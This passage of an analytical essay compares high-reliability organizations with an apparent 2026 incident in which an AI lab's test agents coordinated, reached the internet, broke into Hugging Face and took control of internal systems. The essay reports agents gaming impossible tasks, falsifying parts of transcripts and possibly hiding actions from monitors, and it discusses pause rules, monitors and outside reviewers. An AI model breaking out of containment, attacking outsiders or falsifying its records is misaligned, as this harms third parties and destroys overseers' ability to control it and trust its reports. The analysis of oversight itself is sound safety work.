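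After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that someone had taken control of the service. They shut it down the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI says that at the time of the shutdown, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or realize how much it mattered. One OpenAI team had seen it about six weeks earlier, and the responders to the June alert had identified it only eight days before. As at Davis-Besse, staff had noticed the symptoms separately, and the people in charge did not connect them.

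The case differs from Columbia, where engineers wanted to check for damage and managers refused. OpenAI does not describe any superior overruling the on-call staff on 27 June. The people closest to the problem had the main facts and thought the test could continue. They acted more like the operator on the Harry S. Truman who saw a flickering ready light and tried to deal with it himself. The staff may have had good reasons, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and an alert from one can easily look like a sign that the test is working.

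Schulman's rule for nuclear control rooms is to shut down in any unanalysed condition. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped the test on 27 June, because nobody there had analysed a case of supposedly isolated agents working together. Stopping then would have given the company two weeks to investigate before the attack.

It might not have been enough, however, because stopping work helps only if the people who restart it understand why they had to stop. OpenAI did stop the tests in July, and restarted them within two days after repairing the particular faults it had found. By then, the research model had also been through weeks of training in which agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, and OpenAI later found that such behaviour had sometimes earned rewards.

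The table follows OpenAI's timeline, except that the date on which Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach.

| What the agents did | Who noticed, and when | What was halted |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages from 12 May and reached the internet by 26 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | OpenAI reports no halt |
| Took control of an internal service on 26 June | A monitoring tool and on-call staff, 27 June | Nothing, on the staff's advice |
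| Overloaded the service on 4 July | Monitoring systems and responders, 5 July | The service, and the hacking tests until 7 July |
| Attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | The agents' access, by Hugging Face on 13 July |
| Gained wider control of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | A monitoring tool, the same day | The hacking tests, starting five and a half hours after the alert |

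### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack within about two days. IT Brief Australia reports that the company used language models to sort important security signals from routine ones, and that connecting those signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, identified the intruder as an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose system it was. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

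OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began, while investigating a 19 July alert about agents' activity inside its own network. Responders examining files the agents had left on an outside service found Hugging Face credentials and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and Hugging Face's quick announcement probably helped because it gave OpenAI a known incident to compare with its own.

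On 19 July, responders began to stop the hacking tests five and a half hours after the alert, and by then the agents had extended their control of OpenAI's systems. The next day OpenAI blocked the test from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July somebody found one more version and shut that down too. Although leadership had clearly decided to stop the work, stopping all of it took ten days because staff could shut down only the systems they knew about.

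Other incidents took longer to discover. In August, OpenAI learned that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier. Whatever power its managers had to stop the agents, they could not have used it at the time because they did not know about the access. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of these organizations presumably had not complained, so relying on complaints would have been a poor way to find the incidents.

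OpenAI's main American rival, Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July that its own models had also broken into outside organizations, in incidents dating back to April. The earliest case became public three to four months after it happened. Anthropic may have noticed and stopped the activity well before the announcement, so this delay does not show how long detection took. But Anthropic disclosed these breaches nine days after OpenAI publicly admitted its own, and that admission seems likely to have prompted other companies to check their records.

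### The agents as frontline

In OpenAI's tests, the frontline workers were AI agents, and they were the first to detect that something was wrong. METR, a non-profit that studies whether humans could lose control of AI systems, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

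The agents were also quite well organized. One handed out hundreds of assignments, which others divided further. They adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage their joint work. This gave them a kind of authority to stop and correct one another, but they used it to coordinate a search for ways to cheat on the test.

Much of the cheating came from a fault in the test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and at least some of these appear to be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A person given an impossible task would probably complain to whoever set it. The agents' training had rewarded persistence and sometimes rewarded getting results in unintended ways, and they rarely gave up. A company that wants AI systems to report problems would have to reward reporting at least as much as finding a way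 around them.

Agents' own records are also imperfect evidence. METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if the investigators looked at different records, but it matters which is closer to the truth because OpenAI's new safeguards depend heavily on reading what agents do and think.

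### New rules for stopping

OpenAI now has automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and those people have the authority to end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

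This is a large change from 27 June, when responders let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Responders now have to stop unless they can show that it is safe to continue. NASA's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof when they asked for photographs of Columbia's wing. If the new system meets its targets, a serious alert should lead to a pause within about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

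The rule will be hard to follow if most alerts turn out to be false. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a week, one of which is dangerous, and its monitors catch that one but also wrongly flag one session in 20,000. Staff will get 51 alerts, 50 of them false. Someone who has investigated 50 harmless alerts in a row will be tempted to clear the next one quickly. These figures are invented, but any monitor watching a vast number of mostly harmless sessions will have this problem to some degree. OpenAI could adopt the carriers' practice of never penalizing an honest false alarm, but it would also have to accept many interrupted experiments.

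OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but not very reassuring, because a monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack and the staff who investigated it decided to let the test run. Paging the team earlier would have helped only if the new rule about when to pause had also been in force.

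The company also promises to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests this was unclear before. Its report does not explain who could have overruled the on-call staff in June, or whether the staff could have stopped the test without asking anyone.

### The pauses

OpenAI has since stopped work on a much larger scale. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The company paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Late that month, it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests.

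These decisions are good evidence that a leading company can halt valuable work for safety reasons. Two of them also show internal checks working before an outsider had to complain. In September, OpenAI responded to limited internet access, which had not been enough to stop work in late May. With Astra, testers found a problem while the company could still withhold the model from the public. But the pauses in July and August followed a public attack on another company, when a failure to act would have been hard to defend.

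We know less about who made the decisions. On 19 July the incident responders stopped the hacking tests, so frontline staff acted first. In its statements, OpenAI attributes the decisions on the larger pauses only to the company. Executives received regular reports during the July response, and halting the main training runs of a company this size almost certainly required their approval. It isn't publicly clear whether researchers asked for these pauses, whether anyone had asked earlier and been refused, or who first proposed shelving Astra. This matters for judging how well the company can correct itself, because if frontline staff can get a training run stopped, the company can respond to dangers its executives haven't noticed.

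The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training and internal use of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, three weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company has strengthened containment, partly by moving work into offline environments, and has used its strongest models to look for ways out of it.

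Those models did find ways to escape and to communicate with one another, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This leaves open whether a harder route exists, and agents had already shown in July that they would work on difficult problems for days. NASA took two and a half years to fly the shuttle again after Columbia, but engineers can repair software much faster than a spacecraft, so 11 days is not necessarily too short. However, OpenAI, which lost money during the pause, also judged when it was safe to end it, and no outside body had to agree.

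### Outside reviewers

OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine the incident while its own investigation was still under way. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI invited them back twice, to answer questions they had raised and to fill gaps they had found in the data. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they did much of the analysis with AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable.

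They were not asked to examine how OpenAI had responded or whether its planned repairs were adequate, so we have an independent account of what the agents did but not of why the staff let the June test continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

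METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector has less reason to worry about this, because a power company can't refuse to let the inspector in.

On 22 October, the two groups published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified this. The possibility of hidden actions is a reason for caution about the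 new rules for stopping, since staff can't respond if the monitors fail to alert them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced that METR's staff would have "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's staff may share most information with METR but not the designs of its models, because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators.

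### Staff dissent and the dismissals

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed it, later put the number of signatories at 1,386. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was 8% to 10% of everyone who worked at such companies, which would imply a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 people.

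The signatories appealed to the US government, presumably because a manager who hears a concern can stop a faulty test but can't remove competitive pressure. The letter shows that many employees were willing to disagree with their employers in public. It doesn't show how many of the other 90% disagreed with the signatories or were afraid to sign. At least one researcher resigned from Anthropic, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading.

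Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. All three had publicly criticized the direction of AI development, and Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact at OpenAI for METR and Redwood. Not long before, he had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

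According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected three employees of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some employees had set their messages to the researcher to disappear. The company says it fired the three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

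The researchers give a different account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing any company secrets. Korbak says he was told only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She says she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

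Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. AI companies have valuable secrets, and a researcher can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. Someone might use disappearing messages to leak, or out of ordinary caution about privacy. But the three were central to OpenAI's work with outside reviewers, and the company dismissed them together, within weeks of promising those reviewers more access.

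SB 53 might protect them less than one would expect. All three worked in safety, so they could probably claim to be covered employees, and the act would protect anything they told their managers about a catastrophic danger. If they could show that such a report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But the act does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood. OpenAI had no equivalent of a nuclear plant's resident federal inspectors. The outsiders who understood the problem best were private researchers, and OpenAI decided what its staff could tell them.

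The disputed information also bears directly on safety. The three researchers say they had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand. If they were right, outside reviewers would need to know something about those designs to judge whether monitoring still worked. But designs are among a company's most valuable secrets, and Anthropic withholds this category of information from METR.

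In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three researchers asked the company to keep working with outside reviewers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with these recommendations. The researchers also warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking. That effect does not depend on which side is right about the leaks, because while the details remain secret, other employees have to guess which conversations with outsiders could get them fired. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

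## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the failures, someone inside the organization saw a sign of trouble in time to act. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. NASA's film analysts noticed the foam strike the morning after Columbia's launch, and workers at Davis-Besse photographed rust on the reactor lid two years before anyone found the hole in it. The table compares conditions that might explain why some organizations acted on such signs and others did not. Its entries are rough judgements. Several organizations did well against one danger and badly against another.

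| Case | Agreement on goals | Speed of feedback | Knowledge of the technology | Who may stop work | Treatment of false alarms | Outside watchers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | Close in peacetime, weaker in combat | Seconds on deck, longer for poor upkeep | Deep, but spread across the crew | Anyone on the flight deck | No penalty | Few beyond the Navy | Few serious setting errors; four preventable accidents in 2024–25 |
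| Air traffic control | Close | Seconds for a conflict, years for a bad route | Deep | Each controller, one aircraft at a time | A needless question costs little | NTSB, which can only advise | Collisions very rare; 67 deaths in 2025 |
| Nuclear plants | Safety, with pressure to keep running | Seconds in the control room, years for corrosion | Deep, with known gaps | Control-room operators and radiation staff | Accepted as the price of caution | NRC and INPO | Diablo Canyon ran well; Davis-Besse had a near miss |
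| NASA and Columbia | Safety, against a launch schedule | Two weeks, with no view of the damage | Poor for foam strikes | Mission managers | Engineers had to prove the need to look | None during the flight | Seven deaths |
| Nuclear weapons command | Readiness and safety in conflict | Minutes for a warning, years for a bad procedure | Good for parts, poor for combinations | Senior officers and civilian leaders | Officers ended the alert but often left its cause | Almost none, because of secrecy | No accidental war; repeated near misses |
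| Hospitals | Shared, but treatment carries risks too | Slow and ambiguous | Partial, since patients differ | Any staff at some hospitals | Thanks at some, fear of blame at others | Accreditors | More reports; mixed evidence on serious harm |
| AI companies, mainly OpenAI | Safety, against speed | Minutes to weeks | Poor | Unclear in June 2026, staff on call since | Staff must now pause unless they can show the alarm is false | Reviewers the company invites | Break-in at Hugging Face, then several pauses |

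### Fast dangers and slow ones

Agreement on goals does not distinguish the successes from the failures very well. Nobody in the Strategic Air Command wanted an accidental war, and nobody at NASA wanted to lose a shuttle. Outside oversight doesn't distinguish them either, since the carriers had little of it, while Davis-Besse had both a federal regulator and industry reviewers.

Speed of feedback explains the differences better. The most useful comparisons are between a danger with fast feedback and one with slow feedback in the same organization or industry, because discipline, budgets and training are then roughly alike. Controllers correct a conflict between two aircraft in seconds, but the FAA left a badly placed helicopter route on its charts for decades. A reactor operator can shut down a plant because of one odd reading, but managers at Davis-Besse let acid eat into the reactor's lid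 for years. Carrier crews are good at waving off a bad landing, yet the Truman's leaders let maintenance of its arresting gear collapse.

A slow danger gives people more time to deal with it, but it isn't necessarily easier to handle, because a long time can pass without anything bad happening and there is no particular day on which somebody has to decide.

Who bears the burden of proof also matters. On a flight deck or in a reactor control room, doubt is enough reason to stop, and those who want to resume have to satisfy themselves that it is safe. At NASA and at OpenAI in June, those who wanted to stop or check bore the burden, as they did at the NRC over Davis-Besse if the agency's inspector general was right. The cost of stopping can't fully explain this difference, because an idle reactor is very expensive and operators can still shut one down on their own judgement.

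Seven cases are too few for a much finer analysis. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of those. A reader who wanted to credit the carriers' success to their discipline, or to their lack of commercial pressure, could find support in the same table.

### From noticing to repair

"Error detection" covers four separate steps. Someone has to notice the problem and report it to a person who can act. That person has to believe it matters. Then someone has to fix the cause, not just the latest instance.

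| Step | Failures at this step |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Strategic Air Command had not imagined that its own bomber could crash and look like a Soviet attack. OpenAI took weeks to learn that agents had entered a Medicare portal. |
| Reporting | Officers at Malmstrom hid their tampering with the missiles. The Truman's operator saw a flickering light and did not call "foul deck". |
| Being believed | NASA's managers dismissed the foam strike. Managers at Davis-Besse preferred a harmless explanation for the acid. OpenAI's on-call staff thought the June test could continue. |
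| Changing the cause | The FAA left the helicopter route in place. NORAD went on running tests on live warning systems after the Moorestown alarm. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within two days. Hospitals gathered more reports without clearly reducing serious harm. |

An organization that is good at three of these steps can still be bad at correcting itself. Suppose three steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fourth succeeds only 20% of the time. About 15% of problems would then get repaired (0.9³ × 0.2). Perfecting the three good steps would raise this to 20%, whereas improving the bad one to 50% would raise it to 36%. If a hospital's main difficulty is that nobody has the time or budget to fix reported problems, training everyone to speak up would help less than providing that time and budget.

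The steps also affect one another. NASA's engineers stopped asking for photographs after managers turned them down. An outsider who interviewed them in the last week of January 2003 might have found them reluctant to speak and recommended assertiveness training, but they had become reluctant because nobody had acted on what they said.

Stop authority works so well on a flight deck partly because a sailor can stop a landing without first convincing anyone. But he has no similar power over causes, and a crew could wave off aircraft every day for the same reason without anyone fixing it. Reviewing small errors would help. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, most pilots review how they keep a lookout after a near miss in the air, but a pilot who followed high-reliability principles would also do so after straying slightly into the wrong airspace, or merely heading towards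 it.

### The engineers' critique

Much of high-reliability theory is about the people who do hazardous work and how they treat one another. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that this emphasis leaves out the design of the system those people work in.

**Reliability and safety.** A part can be reliable and still make the whole system dangerous, as with the bomb alarm at Thule. Investigators attributed the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, to parts that all worked as specified. Its legs normally produced a spurious signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as evidence of landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. Nobody had considered how the legs and the software would interact. More conscientious work on either would not have helped, and a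 backup computer running the same software would also have shut off the engines too early.

Safety and reliability can also conflict. A carrier would have fewer accidents if it launched only its best pilots in perfect weather, but it would prepare them poorly for combat. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an operator who prevents an accident by breaking a dangerous rule. High-reliability researchers praise such operators, but in engineering terms these operators are safe and unreliable, because they did not do what the rules specified.

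The Berkeley group can answer that by reliability it meant an organization's success at avoiding disaster while still providing its service, not the reliability of components. Rochlin's 1993 criteria, which Roberts reproduces, include that the organization cannot easily trade safety for capacity and that outsiders will soon notice and criticize a decline in either. The Navy may congratulate a sailor for stopping a landing, even though this makes the ship a little less reliable at landing aircraft. I think the group's definition answers most of the charge against the original research. The charge still applies to organizations that copy the pattern by asking each employee to be more careful, because a system can be badly designed even when every employee does their job correctly.

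**How difficult the systems were.** Leveson and her colleagues also deny that the Berkeley cases refuted Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors and the flight into phases, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it does harm. In peacetime, a carrier can delay aircraft or send them elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organizations had nearly full technical knowledge of their work, whereas people in an interactively complex system cannot foresee all the interactions. The space shuttle was very different. Dulac and colleagues report that a little over 4,000 of its most critical components had over 3,000 waivers, which allowed the shuttle to fly with unresolved problems.

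The best reply to the 2009 article is the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The article lists the systems behind the high-reliability claims as two aircraft carriers, air traffic control, an electricity grid and firefighting teams. It omits Diablo Canyon, although Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, confirms that the group added the plant to its sample. Perrow had put nuclear plants among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. Leveson and her colleagues could respond that plants differ in design. One plant's good safety record is also weak evidence against a theory about rare accidents.

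The claim of full knowledge is also less sweeping than it sounds. In the same passage, La Porte and Consolini describe people who feared being lulled into thinking they had prepared for everything. Rochlin and colleagues doubted that anyone in the Navy knew every task on a carrier.

Coupling may also depend partly on what an organization does. Weick argued from his study of a 1977 airport collision at Tenerife that complexity and coupling change with the situation (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, *HRO and RE*, 2019). A controller who spaces aircraft more widely before a storm, for example, loosens the system's coupling. Perrow admitted that he might have judged the complexity and coupling of some systems partly by how often they had accidents, so his classification can't settle whether the Berkeley cases were easy ones.

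Even so, I think Leveson and her colleagues are right that an organization should copy the room for error in high-reliability organizations along with the questioning and the authority to stop operations, because all three helped make them safe. The controllers' habits worked in airspace whose designers had left room for error. At Reagan National, the helicopter route and the approach to runway 33 left almost none, and the same habits were not enough.

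**Conflicting goals.** The article says it is easy to put safety first when safety is most of the mission. A carrier captain who cancels peacetime flying in bad weather loses some training, whereas a chemical company manager who stops production loses what the company exists to make. SUBSAFE is the only programme the article credits with fully putting safety first, and it has few conflicts because a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission.

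Rochlin and colleagues would dispute this picture of the carriers, where they saw more tension between safety and efficiency than at their other sites. The Truman's accidents suggest that both views are partly right, since the crew kept the carriers' rules in wartime but lost many of the habits that went with them. Safety and efficiency may also conflict less than managers suppose. Leveson's team simulated NASA's programme to return to the Moon and found that hurrying development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo so much work, and made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both schedule and cost. These results surprised the managers who saw them, though they depend on the simulation's assumptions.

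**Local decisions.** In 1987 a ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen traced the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look sensible to the people who made it, but no one involved could see how the decisions would combine. Leveson and her colleagues conclude that frontline workers often lack the information to judge what is safe for the whole system. Departing from procedures sometimes prevents accidents and sometimes causes them, and people can usually tell which only afterward.

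The article's account of stop authority is more precise than most. A sailor's authority extends only to calling off a landing, which puts the aircraft in a safer position, and there is usually little other traffic near a carrier. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and the article reports recent near misses of this kind. The pilot should still be free to climb away, but somebody has to arrange the runways and traffic so that it is safe to do so.

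However, high-reliability researchers never proposed unlimited discretion, since the managers they describe can still step in. The article recommends working out safe responses centrally and training people in them, which is close to Weick's idea of centralizing through training. Weick and Leveson disagree mainly about where an understanding of the whole system should come from. Weick relies largely on the crew, while Leveson wants engineers to analyse the hazards beforehand.

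The cases partly support each. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test continue, nobody at the company had complete information that could have guided them. At NASA and the FAA, by contrast, people higher up had a wider view than the engineers and controllers below them but made worse judgements.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first list the constraints that must hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then identify who or what enforces each constraint, which assumptions about the system's state that person or machine relies on, and what feedback would correct a false assumption. A shuttle manager who thinks of foam as a maintenance matter is relying on a false assumption. The method is good at exposing missing feedback, and it could have shown that nobody was combining the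 data on close calls around Reagan National. The article's main support for STAMP is a list of systems to which analysts have applied it. The list shows that the method is practical, but not that organizations using it have fewer accidents.

### What "expertise" has to mean

The Tenerife collision is also a problem for deference to expertise, because the crew followed that principle if it means deferring to whoever is best at the job. A KLM jumbo jet began its take-off in fog while a Pan Am jumbo was still on the runway. The KLM captain, Jacob van Zanten, was one of the airline's senior training pilots. When his flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, van Zanten answered firmly that it was. Nobody questioned him further, and the collision killed 583 people.

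"Expertise" can mean general skill or knowledge of the problem at hand, and van Zanten had only the first. The two often go together, so people treat general skill as a sign that someone knows the problem. Even Leveson and colleagues list the principle as "deference to experience". NASA's managers also mistook general skill for knowledge of the problem when they relied on their tile specialist.

A crew often can't tell beforehand who knows most about the problem at hand, so defining expertise as that knowledge is not quite enough. The flight engineer at Tenerife doubted that the runway was clear but did not know it was blocked, and van Zanten had no evidence that it was clear. To cover such cases, the principle needs different rules for stopping and continuing. Anyone's reasonable doubt should be enough to make the crew stop or check, if stopping is safe. A decision to continue should rest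 with the person who has the best evidence on that question, and neither confidence nor a distinguished career counts as evidence.

On this reading, van Zanten would still have flown the aircraft without a crew vote, but he would have had to ask the tower about the runway before continuing. Airlines later began training crews to question their captains, and captains to welcome the questions, an approach called crew resource management.

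The rule has a drawback when stopping is dangerous. A pilot near takeoff speed may do more harm by braking than by taking off, so crews need to raise doubts early and agree in advance on when it is too late to stop.

### The trouble with studying successes

The Berkeley researchers chose organizations for their success and had no matched set of failures to compare them with, so it is hard to tell which of the habits they found mattered. Suppose nine in ten very safe organizations hold a daily safety meeting. The meeting might matter if only three in ten accident-prone organizations hold one, but it would not explain the difference in safety if nine in ten do.

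Roberts tells a story, which she calls apocryphal, about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the gesture was left over from holding the horses. Researchers who admired the crew's shooting might have listed the clenched fist as a good practice. Roberts thinks the organizations she studied probably had such relics too, but her team did not know their histories well enough to recognize them.

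The standard of success was also loose. *What do we really know about HROs*, a short review for companies, says the original organizations were nearly free of error "in the researchers' view in any case". Roberts once proposed counting how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but had not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous plant could fail at any second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a plant with a disaster every day would pass. They prefer to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same time. They add, without giving figures, that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities.

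The researchers mostly studied parts of organizations. Flight operations are only part of what a carrier does, and Roberts concedes that her team may have solved the wrong problem by examining only part of the organization. She wants more research on how organizations contribute to one another's failures. The collision over the Potomac illustrates why, since the FAA, the Army and the airline each held part of the evidence.

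Perrow suspected the Berkeley group of "going native", or getting too close to the people it studied to judge them. Bourrier notes that Perrow and Sagan relied on documents written after the event, which have their own bias. Investigators who search an organization's records after a disaster will nearly always find ignored warnings, but they seldom search the records of similar organizations that had no disaster. Bourrier also mentions that the Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organization. That may be correct, but if researchers can leave out every organization that fails, no failure will count against the theory.

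A better study would compare organizations that use the same technology and have different safety records. Bourrier partly did this in her fieldwork at several nuclear plants, but she compared how people worked rather than how many accidents they had. Comparing accident records is hard because accidents are so rare. Suppose well-run reactors have a serious accident once in 1,000 years of operation and badly run ones once in 200. If researchers watched fifty of each for ten years, the well-run group would have a 61% chance of no serious accident and the badly run group an 8% chance. Near misses are common enough to count, but the organizations that report them most honestly will appear to have the most.

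## Whether a leading AI actor could meet the conditions

The hope that an AI leader could be both centrally commanded and self-correcting rests on four premises:

1. An AI leader needs coherence to use its lead well.
2. It also needs self-correction.
3. High-reliability organizations have both.
4. The conditions that let them have both could hold at an AI leader.

If all four conditions hold, a leading AI actor could be both centrally commanded and self-correcting, although a particular leader might still fail to be. Few people would dispute that it needs to be both. An order to stop achieves little if some departments carry on, and in July 2026 OpenAI needed ten days to shut down every version of one research model. A leader also has to be able to correct itself because it would reach mistakes before anyone else, and no company further ahead could warn it.

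High-reliability organizations are both centrally commanded and self-correcting, but mostly when dealing with dangers that quickly become apparent. They are also coherent mainly in carrying out tasks that others set. An aircraft carrier's officers argue over the next day's flying and then follow one plan, but the president and Congress decide whether the ship goes to war. A leading AI actor might have to choose its own strategy in a situation nobody has experienced. The Berkeley researchers did not study whether the habits they found would help with that.

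### Errors of execution, judgment and aims

An organization makes an error of execution when it fails to do what it meant to do, and an error of technical judgment when it does what it meant to do but is wrong about how the technology behaves. It can also understand the technology and do the work well but pursue the wrong aim.

| Kind of error | Example from the cases | Possible example at an AI leader |
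|---|---|---|
| Execution | A crew sets an arresting engine for the wrong weight | An engineer leaves a test environment connected to the internet |
| Technical judgment | Managers believe foam is too light to damage a shuttle's wing | Researchers trust a model because it passed tests that it could recognize as tests |
| Aims | A crew fights skilfully in a war that its country should not be fighting | The leader uses reliable AI systems to put itself beyond anyone's control |

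The cases are good evidence that a strict hierarchy can catch errors of execution, but mixed evidence that it can catch errors of technical judgment. Departments at Diablo Canyon kept rival explanations open, and NASA brought the Starliner capsule back without its crew. But the managers at Davis-Besse and the FAA officials responsible for Route 4 held on to false beliefs for years, even though others in their organizations knew better.

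The cases offer almost no evidence about whether an organization can correct its aims. A sailor is allowed to stop flight operations but not the war. Most people would want it that way, because they think an elected government should make that decision. Deferring to experts doesn't help with this either, since knowing how to land aircraft doesn't give anyone special insight into whether they should be dropping bombs. If the war were unjust, a crew that was excellent at correcting its own operational mistakes would make it more efficient.

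Outsiders usually have to correct an organization's aims. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the American car industry once defined safety as better roads, driver education and traffic enforcement, which left out the design of the car. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* added harm to pedestrians and the "second collision", in which passengers hit the inside of the vehicle. Under the old definition, a car company whose superb engineers reported every defect could still have sold cars without seatbelts.

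A navy has a government above it that can change its aims. A company far ahead of its rivals might answer to a board, and a government project might answer to voters and courts, but either could become powerful enough to ignore them. High-reliability organizations solved a different problem, so an AI leader could copy them perfectly and still become too powerful for anyone outside it to change its aims.

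### The best case for transfer

Those who think the lessons transfer can point to software companies, which have already applied some of them. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too novel for older research on accidents to apply. Their main example is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large internet services running while their complex software constantly changes. Some of its founders at Google asked colleagues from safety-critical industries what those industries had in common. The answers included rehearsing disasters and reviewing every failure in writing, which site reliability engineers also do.

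Its central tool is the error budget, an amount of failure that managers accept in advance. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, its developers have to postpone new features until it is stable again. Managers can usually overrule this, but they have to justify themselves in a formal review. An engineer who wants to delay a launch doesn't need unusual courage or a persuasive argument, because the managers agreed to the rule before they knew which launch it would delay.

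Kroll and colleagues think this kind of prior agreement determines whether a right to speak up has any effect. A company may let people raise concerns and then argue about each one from scratch, under whatever pressure it faces that week, or it may decide beforehand that a certain kind of concern will stop the work. Sailors and reactor operators have stop authority of the second kind, and OpenAI's new rule for pausing work after a serious alert would work the same way.

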